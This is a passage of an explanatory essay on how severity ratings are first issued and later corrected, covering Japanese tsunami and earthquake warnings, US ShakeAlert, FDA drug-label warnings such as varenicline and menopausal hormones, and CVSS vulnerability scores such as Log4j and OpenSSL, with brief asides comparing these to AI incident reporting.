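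If a check suggests that the magnitude is too low, JMA bases the first warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. It then describes the expected waves in words:

| Category | Estimated height | Published height | Word if the magnitude is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Tsunami Warning | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| Major Tsunami Warning | 5 to 10 m | 10 m | Huge |
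| Major Tsunami Warning | 3 to 5 m | 5 m | Huge |
| Tsunami Warning | 1 to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami Advisory | 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | None |

The bulletin may also compare the expected tsunami with the one in 2011. After about 15 minutes, JMA replaces the words with heights estimated from a more accurate magnitude or from measurements at sea. It installed 80 seismometers that can record very strong shaking without going off scale, so that a moment magnitude should be ready by then.

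Leaving the wave height out of the first warning can make it more accurate, because a saturated magnitude is only a lower limit. The reading of 7.9 meant "about 8 or more", but the agency forecast 3 metres for Iwate, which was the height for an earthquake of exactly 7.9. It had no evidence to exclude 10 metres. "Huge" covers everything above 3 metres, so it would have been correct for Iwate both at 14:50 and when the waves arrived. A resident behind a 5-metre seawall might have stayed at home on hearing "3 metres", but "huge" would not have given them that reason to stay.

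JMA still chose the word to err on the high side. Most earthquakes that trigger the rule will presumably be smaller than the largest possible one. JMA accepts this because a second warning may never reach people who have lost power, as happened in 2011. A low first rating is much harder to correct under those conditions than in an office where everyone can read the next bulletin.

JMA applies similar reasoning to waves it has already measured. In 2011 it announced early observations as small as 0.2 metres, which were correct but may have convinced some people that the danger was minor. Only 7% of the Iwate evacuees who had heard any information heard these observations. JMA now reports coastal waves of up to 1 metre only as "Currently Observing" while a Major Tsunami Warning is in force.

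The published heights are also easy to misread, because each is the upper limit of its class. During a more recent warning, IntelliNews' *Tsunami of 80cm observed at Kuji, Iwate* reported a forecast of 3 metres for the prefecture. A 3-metre forecast now means anything between 1 and 3 metres, so the 80 centimetres measured by then was only 20 centimetres below the forecast range.

### Japan's false earthquake warnings

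JMA also runs an early warning system for earthquake shaking, which detects the first seismic waves near the source and alerts people farther away, often only seconds before the strongest waves arrive. Trains brake automatically or their drivers apply the brakes. Operators have no time to check the estimate before a warning goes out, so a fault in one instrument can trigger a public warning.

At 16:56 on 8 August 2013, a magnitude 2.3 earthquake too weak to feel struck Wakayama, in western Japan. The system estimated its magnitude at 7.8 and forecast shaking of intensity 7, the highest level on Japan's scale. Train operators stopped or delayed services carrying more than 400,000 passengers, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's review of the case (2014). The effects outside the railways were smaller, and 85% of the 1,415 organisations that answered a survey reported no effects.

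The fault was in a land station that handled data from seabed seismometers. A broken receiver put the wrong times on one seismometer's data, and software replaced those data with zeros. The seismometer's normal reading was not zero, so the system registered the jump as violent shaking. JMA stopped using the seabed instruments that day and brought them back on 10 October, after engineers had changed the software to hold the last valid value instead. According to JMA's announcement of the cause (2013), warnings for earthquakes near those instruments could have been 2 to 12 seconds late in the meantime.

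Holding the last value can also cause false estimates. On 18 August 2025, the system briefly estimated a magnitude 4.6 earthquake at 6.4. JMA (2025) traced the error to two instruments in the same seabed network whose readings had exceeded a preset range. The software held their acceleration constant for several seconds and used it to calculate how far the ground had moved. Under a constant acceleration *a*, the displacement after *t* seconds is ½*at*², so holding even 0.1 metres per second squared for four seconds would add 0.8 metres of false movement. JMA widened the permitted range and had both instruments back in use within a week.

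The false warning of 5 January 2018 occurred because the system treated two small earthquakes on opposite sides of the country as one. It placed the source off Ibaraki, on the Pacific coast, but calculated the magnitude from strong readings in Toyama and Ishikawa, on the opposite coast. An earthquake off Ibaraki would have to be very large to shake those prefectures so strongly, so the system forecast shaking of up to "upper 5", which is strong enough to cause damage. No place recorded more than 3. Five days later, at a meeting of JMA's expert panel on early warnings (2018), a member said that the system's checks for abnormal readings were clearly inadequate, since shaking should not be stronger far from the source than near it.

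JMA made three changes, described in a report from the panel's technical group (2019):

- The system ignores a reading if the waves could not have reached that station from the estimated source at that time.
- It does not replace an accurate source location with a later one from the same method.
- Once it has identified two earthquakes as separate, it keeps them separate.

When JMA replayed the data with these changes, the system issued no public warning. The agency planned to install the changes in March 2019, more than a year after the error.

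The system issued another false warning on 4 October 2018, before the changes were ready. It placed an earthquake about 50 kilometres too far offshore and estimated its magnitude at 6.7 instead of 4.6, according to JMA's notice of the same day (2018). Tests showed that data from a newer network of seabed instruments would have prevented the warning. Removing seabed data prevents errors like the one in 2013 but makes errors like this one more likely.

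Overestimates were fairly common in the system's early years. *Japan's Early Earthquake Warning Triggered in Error* (2013) reports that a JMA spokesman counted 31 errors in 135 warnings (23%) between October 2007 and August 2013. It is unclear how large an overestimate had to be to count as an error.

### How the agencies corrected themselves

The US Geological Survey runs a similar system, ShakeAlert, on the West Coast. In October 2023 it estimated a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in California at 5.7, which made the alert area far too large. On 4 December 2025 it sent alerts to people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that the system had previously alerted too many people but had never sent an entirely false alert because of signals from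 the field.

| False or excessive warning | Estimate | Later finding | First correction | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 8 August 2013 | Magnitude 7.8 | Magnitude 2.3 | 4 minutes | Outline after 79 minutes, details after 13 days |
| Japan, 5 January 2018 | Intensity "upper 5" | Intensity 3 | Same day | Same day |
| Japan, 4 October 2018 | Magnitude 6.7 | Magnitude 4.6 | Same day | Same day |
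| US, 4 December 2025 | Magnitude 5.9 | No earthquake | Minutes to an hour | 40 days |

Sources disagree on how quickly USGS cancelled the Nevada alert. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, says it took several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says it took roughly an hour. USGS wrote that there had been no such earthquake and that it was looking into the cause (2 News Nevada, 2025).

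JMA's first correction in 2013 was fast but easy to misunderstand. JMA announced that it had issued an early warning for the earthquake and that no station had recorded an intensity of 1 or more, so readers had to work out that the warning had been wrong. From November 2013, a change to JMA's earthquake bulletins (2013) replaced this message with "We issued an early warning for this earthquake, but no strong shaking was observed." JMA also cut the target time for sending it from about five minutes to about three.

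JMA sends the clearer message only if no station records an intensity of 3 or more. In January 2018 one city in Ibaraki recorded exactly 3, so the case did not qualify, even though the forecast had been far too high. That month, a member of the expert panel asked whether JMA could tell the public when it had overestimated the shaking.

USGS published its findings on the Nevada alert in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Five seismometers had produced misleading signals. Three were affected by faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, one had malfunctioned, and one had picked up local noise in a city. The system's safeguards "proved insufficient", and USGS was changing how the software handles false signals without slowing real alerts.

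Requiring several stations to agree protects against false alerts only if the stations fail independently. If each of five stations had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment, all five would give false readings together once in a million billion moments. But three of the Nevada stations depended on the same communications, so one fault could affect all three, and two more bad readings would then be enough to cause a false alert.

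A year earlier, the system had worked well in almost the same place, when a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City on 9 December 2024. ShakeAlert (2024) published a summary that lets anyone compare the system's estimates with the catalogue value. The first estimate, 16 seconds after the earthquake began, was magnitude 5.7, and the last, at 20 seconds, was 5.8.

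## Drug safety signals and the varenicline warning

Seismologists can usually check a first magnitude within hours, but drug regulators may wait years to find out whether a warning was right. If a man becomes depressed two weeks after starting a new medicine, his doctor can't tell whether the medicine caused it. Regulators look for patterns in many such reports, and they often have to decide whether to issue a warning before anyone has run a trial that could answer that question.

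A warning's place on a drug's label works as a rough severity rating, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't give it a number. The most prominent is the boxed warning, in a black frame at the top of the prescribing information. Less pressing risks go in an ordinary warnings section further down. The FDA can therefore lower a rating without dropping the warning, as it did in 2016 with the stop-smoking drug varenicline.

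### From a single report to a new label

US rules give a drug company 15 calendar days to report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected (not listed on the label). The European Union also allows 15 days for serious reactions, whether or not the label lists them, and 90 days for non-serious ones. The reporting period starts when the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The company doesn't need to know the dose, the cause or what happened to the patient.

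Under the ICH E2D criteria, a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other medically important events also count, such as a seizure treated without admitting the patient. Seriousness differs from intensity, so a mild stroke is usually serious because the patient goes to hospital, while a severe headache that passes by evening isn't. Staff can apply most of these criteria on the first day because they concern what happened to the patient, not why.

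The classification can still change as more information arrives. An invented case shows how the rules work:

| Day | What the company learns | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A doctor reports agitation in a patient on a drug whose label doesn't mention it | Report it as non-serious (within 90 days in the EU, in a periodic report in the US) |
| 10 | A hospital admitted the patient | Report it as serious by day 25 |
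| 30 | The hospital had confused two patients, and this one stayed at home | Report the change to non-serious by day 45 |
| 50 | The patient never took the drug | Withdraw the report and give the reason |

The downgrade on day 30 has the same 15-day limit as the upgrade on day 10. European guidance also forbids a company from dropping a report because it disagrees with the doctor about the cause; the company must record both opinions. This precaution is sensible because the company benefits from a lower rating, as would an AI developer reporting on its own system.

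Companies send these reports in an electronic format called ICH E2B, which keeps one case number through every version. One field marks a report as amended or nullified, and another gives the reason. A company nullifies a report if the whole case was a mistake, such as a duplicate, but not if the reaction turned out to be mild. European regulators keep nullified reports for audits but leave them out of their analyses.

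Researchers who count cases in the FDA's database keep only the latest version of each, as in *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports*. This avoids counting a patient twice, but measuring how often the seriousness recorded in a first report is wrong would require the earlier versions too.

Several reports together may amount to a signal, which is information suggesting a possible new link between a medicine and a harm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes a definition from the medical research body CIOMS that also requires the link to be likely enough to justify checking.

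FDA clinical reviewers look into a potential signal and may study it further in other large databases, such as the insurance claims in the agency's Sentinel System. According to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*, the FDA may then change the label, restrict the drug's use, inform the public or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) divides the work into more formal steps. Its staff or a national regulator first validates the signal by checking that the reports contain enough evidence to justify a closer look and that the label doesn't already cover the problem. The member state responsible for that drug or substance then has 30 days to confirm the signal. The EMA's safety committee then assesses it, often with more data from the company, and recommends a label change, a new study or no action. At every stage before the recommendation,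 officials can say publicly that they are examining a possible link without blaming the drug.

### The reporting odds ratio

Reports of side effects don't show how many people took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can't use them to calculate how common a reaction is. Instead, they check whether the reaction makes up a larger share of reports for one drug than of reports for all other drugs. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR). The figures below are for an invented drug.

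| | Reports of depression | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 60 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 20,000 | d = 980,000 |

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (60/980) / (20,000/980,000) = 3.0

The 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which here runs from 2.3 to 3.9. Analysts commonly flag a drug if it has at least three reports of the reaction and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so they would flag this one.

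Now suppose that the drug has no effect on mood. Last year it had 20 reports of depression and 980 of other reactions, which gives an ROR of 1.0. Then a newspaper ran a story about a user's suicide, and patients and doctors began to report cases of depression they would otherwise not have reported. Depression reports tripled to 60, although no more patients were depressed than before.

The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it covers only chance variation. It becomes narrower relative to the estimate as reports come in. Before the story it ran from 0.6 to 1.6, and afterwards it excludes 1 by a wide margin, even though the signal is false and comes from publicity.

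Publicity can also hide a real signal. If a different story brings in 1,000 extra reports of nausea, b rises to 1,980 and the ROR for depression falls from 3.0 to 1.5, even though the file still contains the same 60 reports of depression.

*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists such "stimulated reporting" among the weaknesses of these databases, along with missing reports, duplicates and the effects of the illness itself. For example, *Unveiling the hidden risk of caspofungin* reports an ROR of about 21 for septic shock, based on 81 cases in the FDA's database. Caspofungin treats serious fungal infections, which can themselves cause septic shock, so the figure may mostly reflect who gets the drug.

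One remedy is to look for the same pattern in another database. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, checked their American results for an acne drug against European reports. An editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, recommends this because an estimate from one database reflects how people report as much as what the drug does. The caspofungin researchers flagged 153 reactions in the American database, 14 in the Japanese one and 11 in a third, although smaller databases would produce fewer flags anyway. A second database also helps less if the same news story ran in both countries.

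Catalogues of AI incidents have a similar weakness. Many of their entries come from news reports, and nobody knows how often people used the same systems without trouble. A rise in reports about one chatbot could mean that it has become more dangerous or that journalists have become more interested in it.

### Varenicline: a boxed warning and a trial

Pfizer began selling the stop-smoking drug varenicline in the United States in 2006, under the name Chantix. Reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour soon followed. The FDA said in November 2007 that it was looking into them, issued stronger advice in February 2008 and required a boxed warning in 2009. It also required a boxed warning for bupropion (Zyban), another stop-smoking drug.

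The FDA acted on case reports, which had no comparison group. Some people become depressed or agitated when they stop smoking without taking any drug, so the reports alone could not show how much of the depression and agitation varenicline caused. The FDA therefore required Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Zyban, to run a large trial when it imposed the warning (FDA, 2016).

The trial, called EAGLES, compared varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches and a placebo. Researchers randomly assigned 8,058 smokers to the four treatments, about 2,000 to each. Half had a stable psychiatric diagnosis, mostly depression or another mood disorder. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which treatment each person was getting. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up.

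The main safety measure combined 16 kinds of psychiatric event, covering 261 medical terms, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. The researchers chose the terms in advance, so no one could pick a definition to suit the results.

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric events, no diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
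| Psychiatric events, with a diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Not smoking in weeks 9 to 24, no diagnosis | 25% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Not smoking in weeks 9 to 24, with a diagnosis | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

For smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis, varenicline was no riskier than the placebo. The 2009 warning therefore overstated the risk for them, although it was reasonable given the evidence the FDA had then.

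The result is less clear for smokers with a diagnosis. Their rate of events was 2.7 percentage points higher on varenicline than on the placebo, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.4 points. The drug may have made no difference or caused an extra event in one patient in 20. The trial could also have missed very rare reactions. Even if none of the 2,016 people on varenicline had a particular reaction, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670.

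The FDA removed the boxed warning on 16 December 2016, after discussing the results with an outside advisory committee in September. It kept a warning lower on the label and added the trial results there. It still advised patients to stop taking the drug and call a doctor if their mood or behaviour changed. *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban* (Perrone, 2016) reported that European regulators had already removed their own warning because of the trial.

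The correction took about seven years, but only a little over three of them were spent collecting data from patients. The trial ran from November 2011 to January 2015. More than two years passed before it began, and almost two more passed between its end and the label change.

The trial also allows an estimate of how the warning affected smokers who refused varenicline because of it. Among 1,000 such smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis, about 140 fewer would have stayed off cigarettes through week 24 than with varenicline if they did as well as the placebo group, or about 70 fewer if they used patches. Among 1,000 with a diagnosis, the differences are 100 and 50, but roughly 27 psychiatric events would have been avoided if varenicline really caused the excess in the trial.

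These figures show that a warning can itself do harm when the product prevents a greater danger, as also happened with a contraceptive pill warning in 1995. They don't give a national total, which also depends on how many smokers refused the drug and how many would have relapsed later.

The severity threshold may also have affected the results. EAGLES counted only moderate and severe psychiatric events. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a later review, counted events of any severity and concluded that bupropion does increase them, although more than 95% of its data on the question came from EAGLES. Including mild events may explain the difference, but the reviewers could not check this from the published data. They cited separate evidence that varenicline does not increase psychiatric events.

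### Rofecoxib: a warning that came too late

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had the opposite problem. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In November 2000, researchers published a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The paper reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The journal's editors later objected that it had left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. Including them brought the count to 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

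The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show directly whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck, which made rofecoxib, favoured the second explanation. For naproxen to account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than trials of aspirin had found. That should have made people doubt this reassuring explanation.

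The FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, without a boxed warning. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a second trial, APPROVe, compared it with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

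Individual reports were of little use here because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one will rarely suspect the painkiller. Sudden hostility in someone who has just started a new pill is much easier to notice. Reporting systems therefore detect unusual harms more readily than common ones, even when the common ones injure many more people. An AI system that slightly raised the rate of common errors in medical records would be hard to detect for the same reason.

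The FDA had stronger evidence against rofecoxib in 2002 than against varenicline in 2009, yet it gave varenicline the stronger warning. In 2007, Congress had passed a law, partly in response to rofecoxib, that gave the FDA the power to order label changes and safety trials for drugs already on sale.

### How often signals lead to action

The 2007 law also requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals. The agency receives more than 2 million reports a year, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and the list shows what reviewers consider worth pursuing among them.

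In a 2022 *BMJ* study, Meera Dhodapkar of Yale and colleagues followed up these lists. According to HealthDay (2022), they counted 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019, of which the FDA had resolved 68.5% by December 2021. The FDA took regulatory action on 78% of the resolved signals, nearly always by changing the drug's label.

The 78% excludes signals that were still open. Of all 603 signals, about 53% had led to action, 15% had ended without action and 32% were unresolved, although even the newest had been on the list for about two years. A patient who reads that a drug is on the list can't assume that the FDA will soon decide either way.

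A label change doesn't prove that the signal was correct. For signals from 2014 and 2015, Dhodapkar and colleagues also looked for outside evidence. Published studies supported only about a third of the FDA's actions, and none of the public assessments from the Sentinel System did, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The researchers suggest that the FDA either relied on evidence it hadn't published or should have investigated more thoroughly.

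The missing support could also mean that nobody had studied the question well. Rare reactions are hard to study, and a regulator may be right to add a warning to a label after a few convincing cases. But if the FDA doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't distinguish a justified precaution from a false signal, or tell later what evidence would justify removing the warning.

### Warnings removed in 2025 and 2026

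The FDA has recently removed warnings from two widely used groups of drugs. On 13 January 2026, the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. These drugs are GLP-1 receptor agonists, which reduce appetite. All three had carried the warning since their approval because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. Drugs of the same class for type 2 diabetes had no such warning, so whether a drug carried it depended partly on what the drug was used for.

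The FDA began to investigate in July 2023, after receiving reports about the new drugs. By January 2024 it had found no link, but it said it could not rule out a small risk because the data were limited (Reuters, 2026). It published this provisional finding together with its uncertainty, and kept the warning while it collected more data.

The FDA then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also compared about 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting a different diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, notes that other studies had similar results. The review took two and a half years, much less time than the varenicline review, because the FDA could pool trials that companies had already run.

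Everyone in the comparison of 2.2 million people had type 2 diabetes, so it is weaker evidence about people who take the drugs only to lose weight. The announcement also gives no estimated risk ratio or margin of error, so readers can't tell how small an increase the FDA could exclude. It does state what data the agency used and how the agency analysed them.

The decision on menopausal hormones was more contentious. These drugs relieve hot flashes and other symptoms, and their boxed warnings were based on the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a set of large randomised trials in the 1990s and early 2000s. On 10 November 2025, the FDA (2025) asked companies to remove heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from those warnings. Information about heart disease and breast cancer stays lower on the labels of drugs that act throughout the body, but the dementia warning is removed entirely.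 Oestrogen-only drugs of this type keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

The FDA's main argument is that the trials studied women older than those who usually start treatment. The women in the WHI trials were 63 on average, and the dementia studies enrolled only women of 65 or over. Women in the United States reach menopause at about 51 and usually start treatment soon afterwards. The agency had also looked at later analyses of younger participants. But there had been no new trial on the scale of EAGLES, and the revision came mainly from a new judgement about which women the old results apply to.

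The argument is strongest for vaginal creams and tablets, which deliver low doses and which the WHI never tested. It is weaker for pills that combine oestrogen with progestin. WHI (2025) takes no position on the boxed warning but notes that these pills increased breast cancer regardless of age. In a commentary on the same page, Jacques Rossouw writes that deaths from breast cancer had also risen significantly after 11 years. Makary, Nguyen and other FDA officials write in *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* that no clinical trial has ever found such a rise.

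FDA commissioner Makary and colleagues also claimed large benefits, citing a 25% to 50% reduction in fatal cardiovascular events and a 35% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. These figures come from papers published in 1991 and 1996, before the WHI results. Women who choose hormones may already be healthier, which can make the drugs look protective, and the WHI found that oral hormones did not prevent heart attacks.

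Much of the criticism was about procedure. In July 2025, Makary invited about a dozen doctors and researchers to a meeting, rather than convening a standing advisory committee as the FDA had for varenicline. Most of those invited already favoured the drugs, and many consulted for drugmakers or prescribed hormones in private practice, according to *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025). Makary called formal committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive."

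Critics told Inside Health Policy that such panels don't have to publish minutes or disclose members' conflicts of interest (*FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*). *Outrage of the Month* (Zeldes and Steinbrook, 2026) quotes the nine living former members of the WHI's safety board, who wrote that every panelist had argued for removing the warnings. It adds that the FDA's literature review did not appear to be public by late February 2026. The FDA did ask for public comments after the July meeting.

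A flawed procedure can still lead to a defensible decision. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, one of the researchers behind the original warning, told Perrone that removing it was a good step, but that the evidence for overall benefits was less conclusive than Makary claimed. The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said that seeing the boxed warning frightened patients, even after half an hour of counselling.

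It is hard to say how much treatment the old warning prevented. According to the FDA, about 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, and about a third of women around that age have moderate or severe hot flashes. That would be roughly 14 million women, but only about 2 million were prescribed hormones that act throughout the body. The US health department, HHS, blames the boxed warnings for the fall in use, but news of the WHI trial probably accounts for part of it. Prescriptions fell after the trial's first results came out in 2002, and the FDA began changing labels only in January 2003.

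The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026. Demand for oestrogen patches then rose, and some patients had trouble finding their usual product. Urology Times (2026) reports that the agency attributed the increase partly to interest following the label changes.

On 30 October 2026, the FDA approved new labels for three menopause patches, again without an advisory committee. Officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

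## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

A skilled researcher can often check the severity rating of a software flaw in days by building a working attack, while drug regulators may need a trial with thousands of patients to find out whether a warning was right. The software industry also has more practice at first ratings than any regulator. Its public list gained about 100,000 newly found flaws between January and mid-November 2026, most with a severity score from 0 to 10.

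A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to read or change data, or to shut down a system. Its severity score measures potential harm, and attackers never exploit most listed flaws.

### From discovery to a severity word

Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it to the software's maker or to another organisation that can add it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The MITRE Corporation maintains the list with US government sponsorship, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, check the report, assign an identifier such as CVE-2021-45046 and publish a short description.

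The flaw may then get a score from up to three places:

- The numbering authority can include one when it publishes the entry. Nearly 80% of participants did so by August 2025.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, has scored entries that arrive without a score since May 2024.
- NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new entries from the CVE list, usually within an hour. Its analysts can add a score of their own, along with the type of flaw and the products affected.

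Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) can use only public information, while a vendor may know details it hasn't published, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit, *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). One flaw can therefore have several scores, each reasonable given what the rater knew.

All of these raters normally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains. A rater answers eight questions about the flaw, a formula turns the answers into a base score, and the score falls into a band with a name:

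| Base score | Severity |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | None |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 9.0 to 10.0 | Critical |

### What the base score measures

The weights below are those of version 3.1. FIRST has since released version 4.0, but many entries still use the older one.

| Input | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
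| Attack complexity (AC) | Does the attack need conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if the scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Must someone else do something, such as click a link? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component's security boundary? | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
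| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much can the attacker read, alter or block? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 for each |

The first four inputs give a figure for how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three give a figure for the damage:

D = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × D if the scope is unchanged

Impact = 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)¹⁵ if the scope changes

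The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes. The rater caps it at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

The inputs to the base score don't include how many people run the software, what they use it for or whether anyone is attacking it. The same flaw gets the same base score in a hospital's infusion pumps and on a student's test server. NIST's *CVE FAQs* states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2024) notes that FIRST agrees and wants users to consider financial losses and the threat of injury separately from the score.

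Users can adjust the base score for their own systems and for changes over time. Version 3.1 includes an optional adjustment for confidence that the flaw exists as described. It multiplies the score by 0.92 if the reports are doubtful, so a 9.8 becomes a 9.1. The adjusted score combines confidence with severity, so a reader who sees only the 9.1 can't tell whether it describes a well-documented flaw or a more severe one that may not exist.

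FIRST defines the base score as a measure of qualities that stay constant over time. Even if a flaw stays the same, what raters know about it can change completely within a week.

### Log4j: from 3.7 to 9.0

Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it, disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server by getting it to log a line of text. That flaw, known as Log4Shell, scored 10. Apache's fix was incomplete, and on 14 December the foundation published a second entry, CVE-2021-45046.

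Apache first described the second flaw as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make a program hang or crash, but only in certain configurations. It scored the flaw at 3.7. Within days, researchers showed that an attacker could also use it to extract data and, in some environments, run code remotely, and Apache raised the score to 9.0.

| Input | First score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
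| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | High | High |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed |
| Confidentiality | None | High |
| Integrity | None | High |
| Availability | Low | High |
| Base score | 3.7 (low) | 9.0 (critical) |

The attack was exactly as difficult as before, so the exploitability is the same in both scores:

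8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

In the first score, D is 0.22 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Adding 2.22 gives 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. In the revised score, D is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and the formula for a changed scope gives an impact of 6.05. The score is 1.08 × (6.05 + 2.22) = 8.93, which rounds up to 9.0.

If Apache had revised the three damage inputs but left the scope unchanged, the score would have been 8.1, or "high". The "critical" rating therefore depended on the scope, which raters often disagree about.

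The first score was a case of under-alerting, because a company that relied on it had little reason to replace the incomplete fix quickly. It was accurate for the effects that Apache had confirmed. But Apache also knew that the previous flaw in the same feature had allowed code execution, so 3.7 was a lower limit, like the Japan Meteorological Agency's magnitude of 7.9 in 2011. The base score format has no way to mark a score as a lower limit.

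CVSS makes the revision easy to follow. Raters publish their eight answers as a line of text called a vector, so anyone can see that Apache changed its assessment of the damage but not of the difficulty. An authority that rates AI incidents could publish its inputs the same way.

### OpenSSL: a "critical" flaw that became "high"

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. On 25 October 2022, its developers announced that a release on 1 November would fix a "critical" flaw. They withheld the details so that attackers couldn't prepare. Many security teams feared another Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys across the web. The developers lowered the rating to "high" when they published the new flaw a week later as CVE-2022-3602.

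The OpenSSL project uses its own severity labels instead of CVSS, and it explained the downgrade on the day of the release. The flaw let an attacker write four bytes past the end of a block of memory, which can allow them to run code. During the week, several organisations tested this on common systems. On some versions of Linux, the four bytes landed in memory the program had not yet used, so nothing happened. Many other systems have protections that would usually make the program crash before the attacker could run code.

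OpenSSL's policy counts a flaw as critical if, for example, remote code execution is likely in common situations. The developers no longer thought this flaw qualified, but they could not rule out code execution everywhere, because other people compile OpenSSL for many different systems.

The alarm led the Fedora project to postpone a new version of its Linux system until mid-November to include the fix. Security teams also spent the week searching their systems for OpenSSL 3, the only affected series, though how many hours this took is hard to say. Some of that work was useful anyway, because a "high" flaw also needs a prompt fix, and a list of affected machines makes the fix faster.

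The first rating was one level too high, but it was reasonable for a memory error of this kind, and the week's delay gave testers time to correct it. The announcement was harder to defend because it gave the public only the word "critical," with no indication that tests were still under way or that the rating might change. The wording "Critical, pending tests on common systems" would have made clear that the rating was provisional while giving attackers almost no information.

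### curl and the "disputed" label

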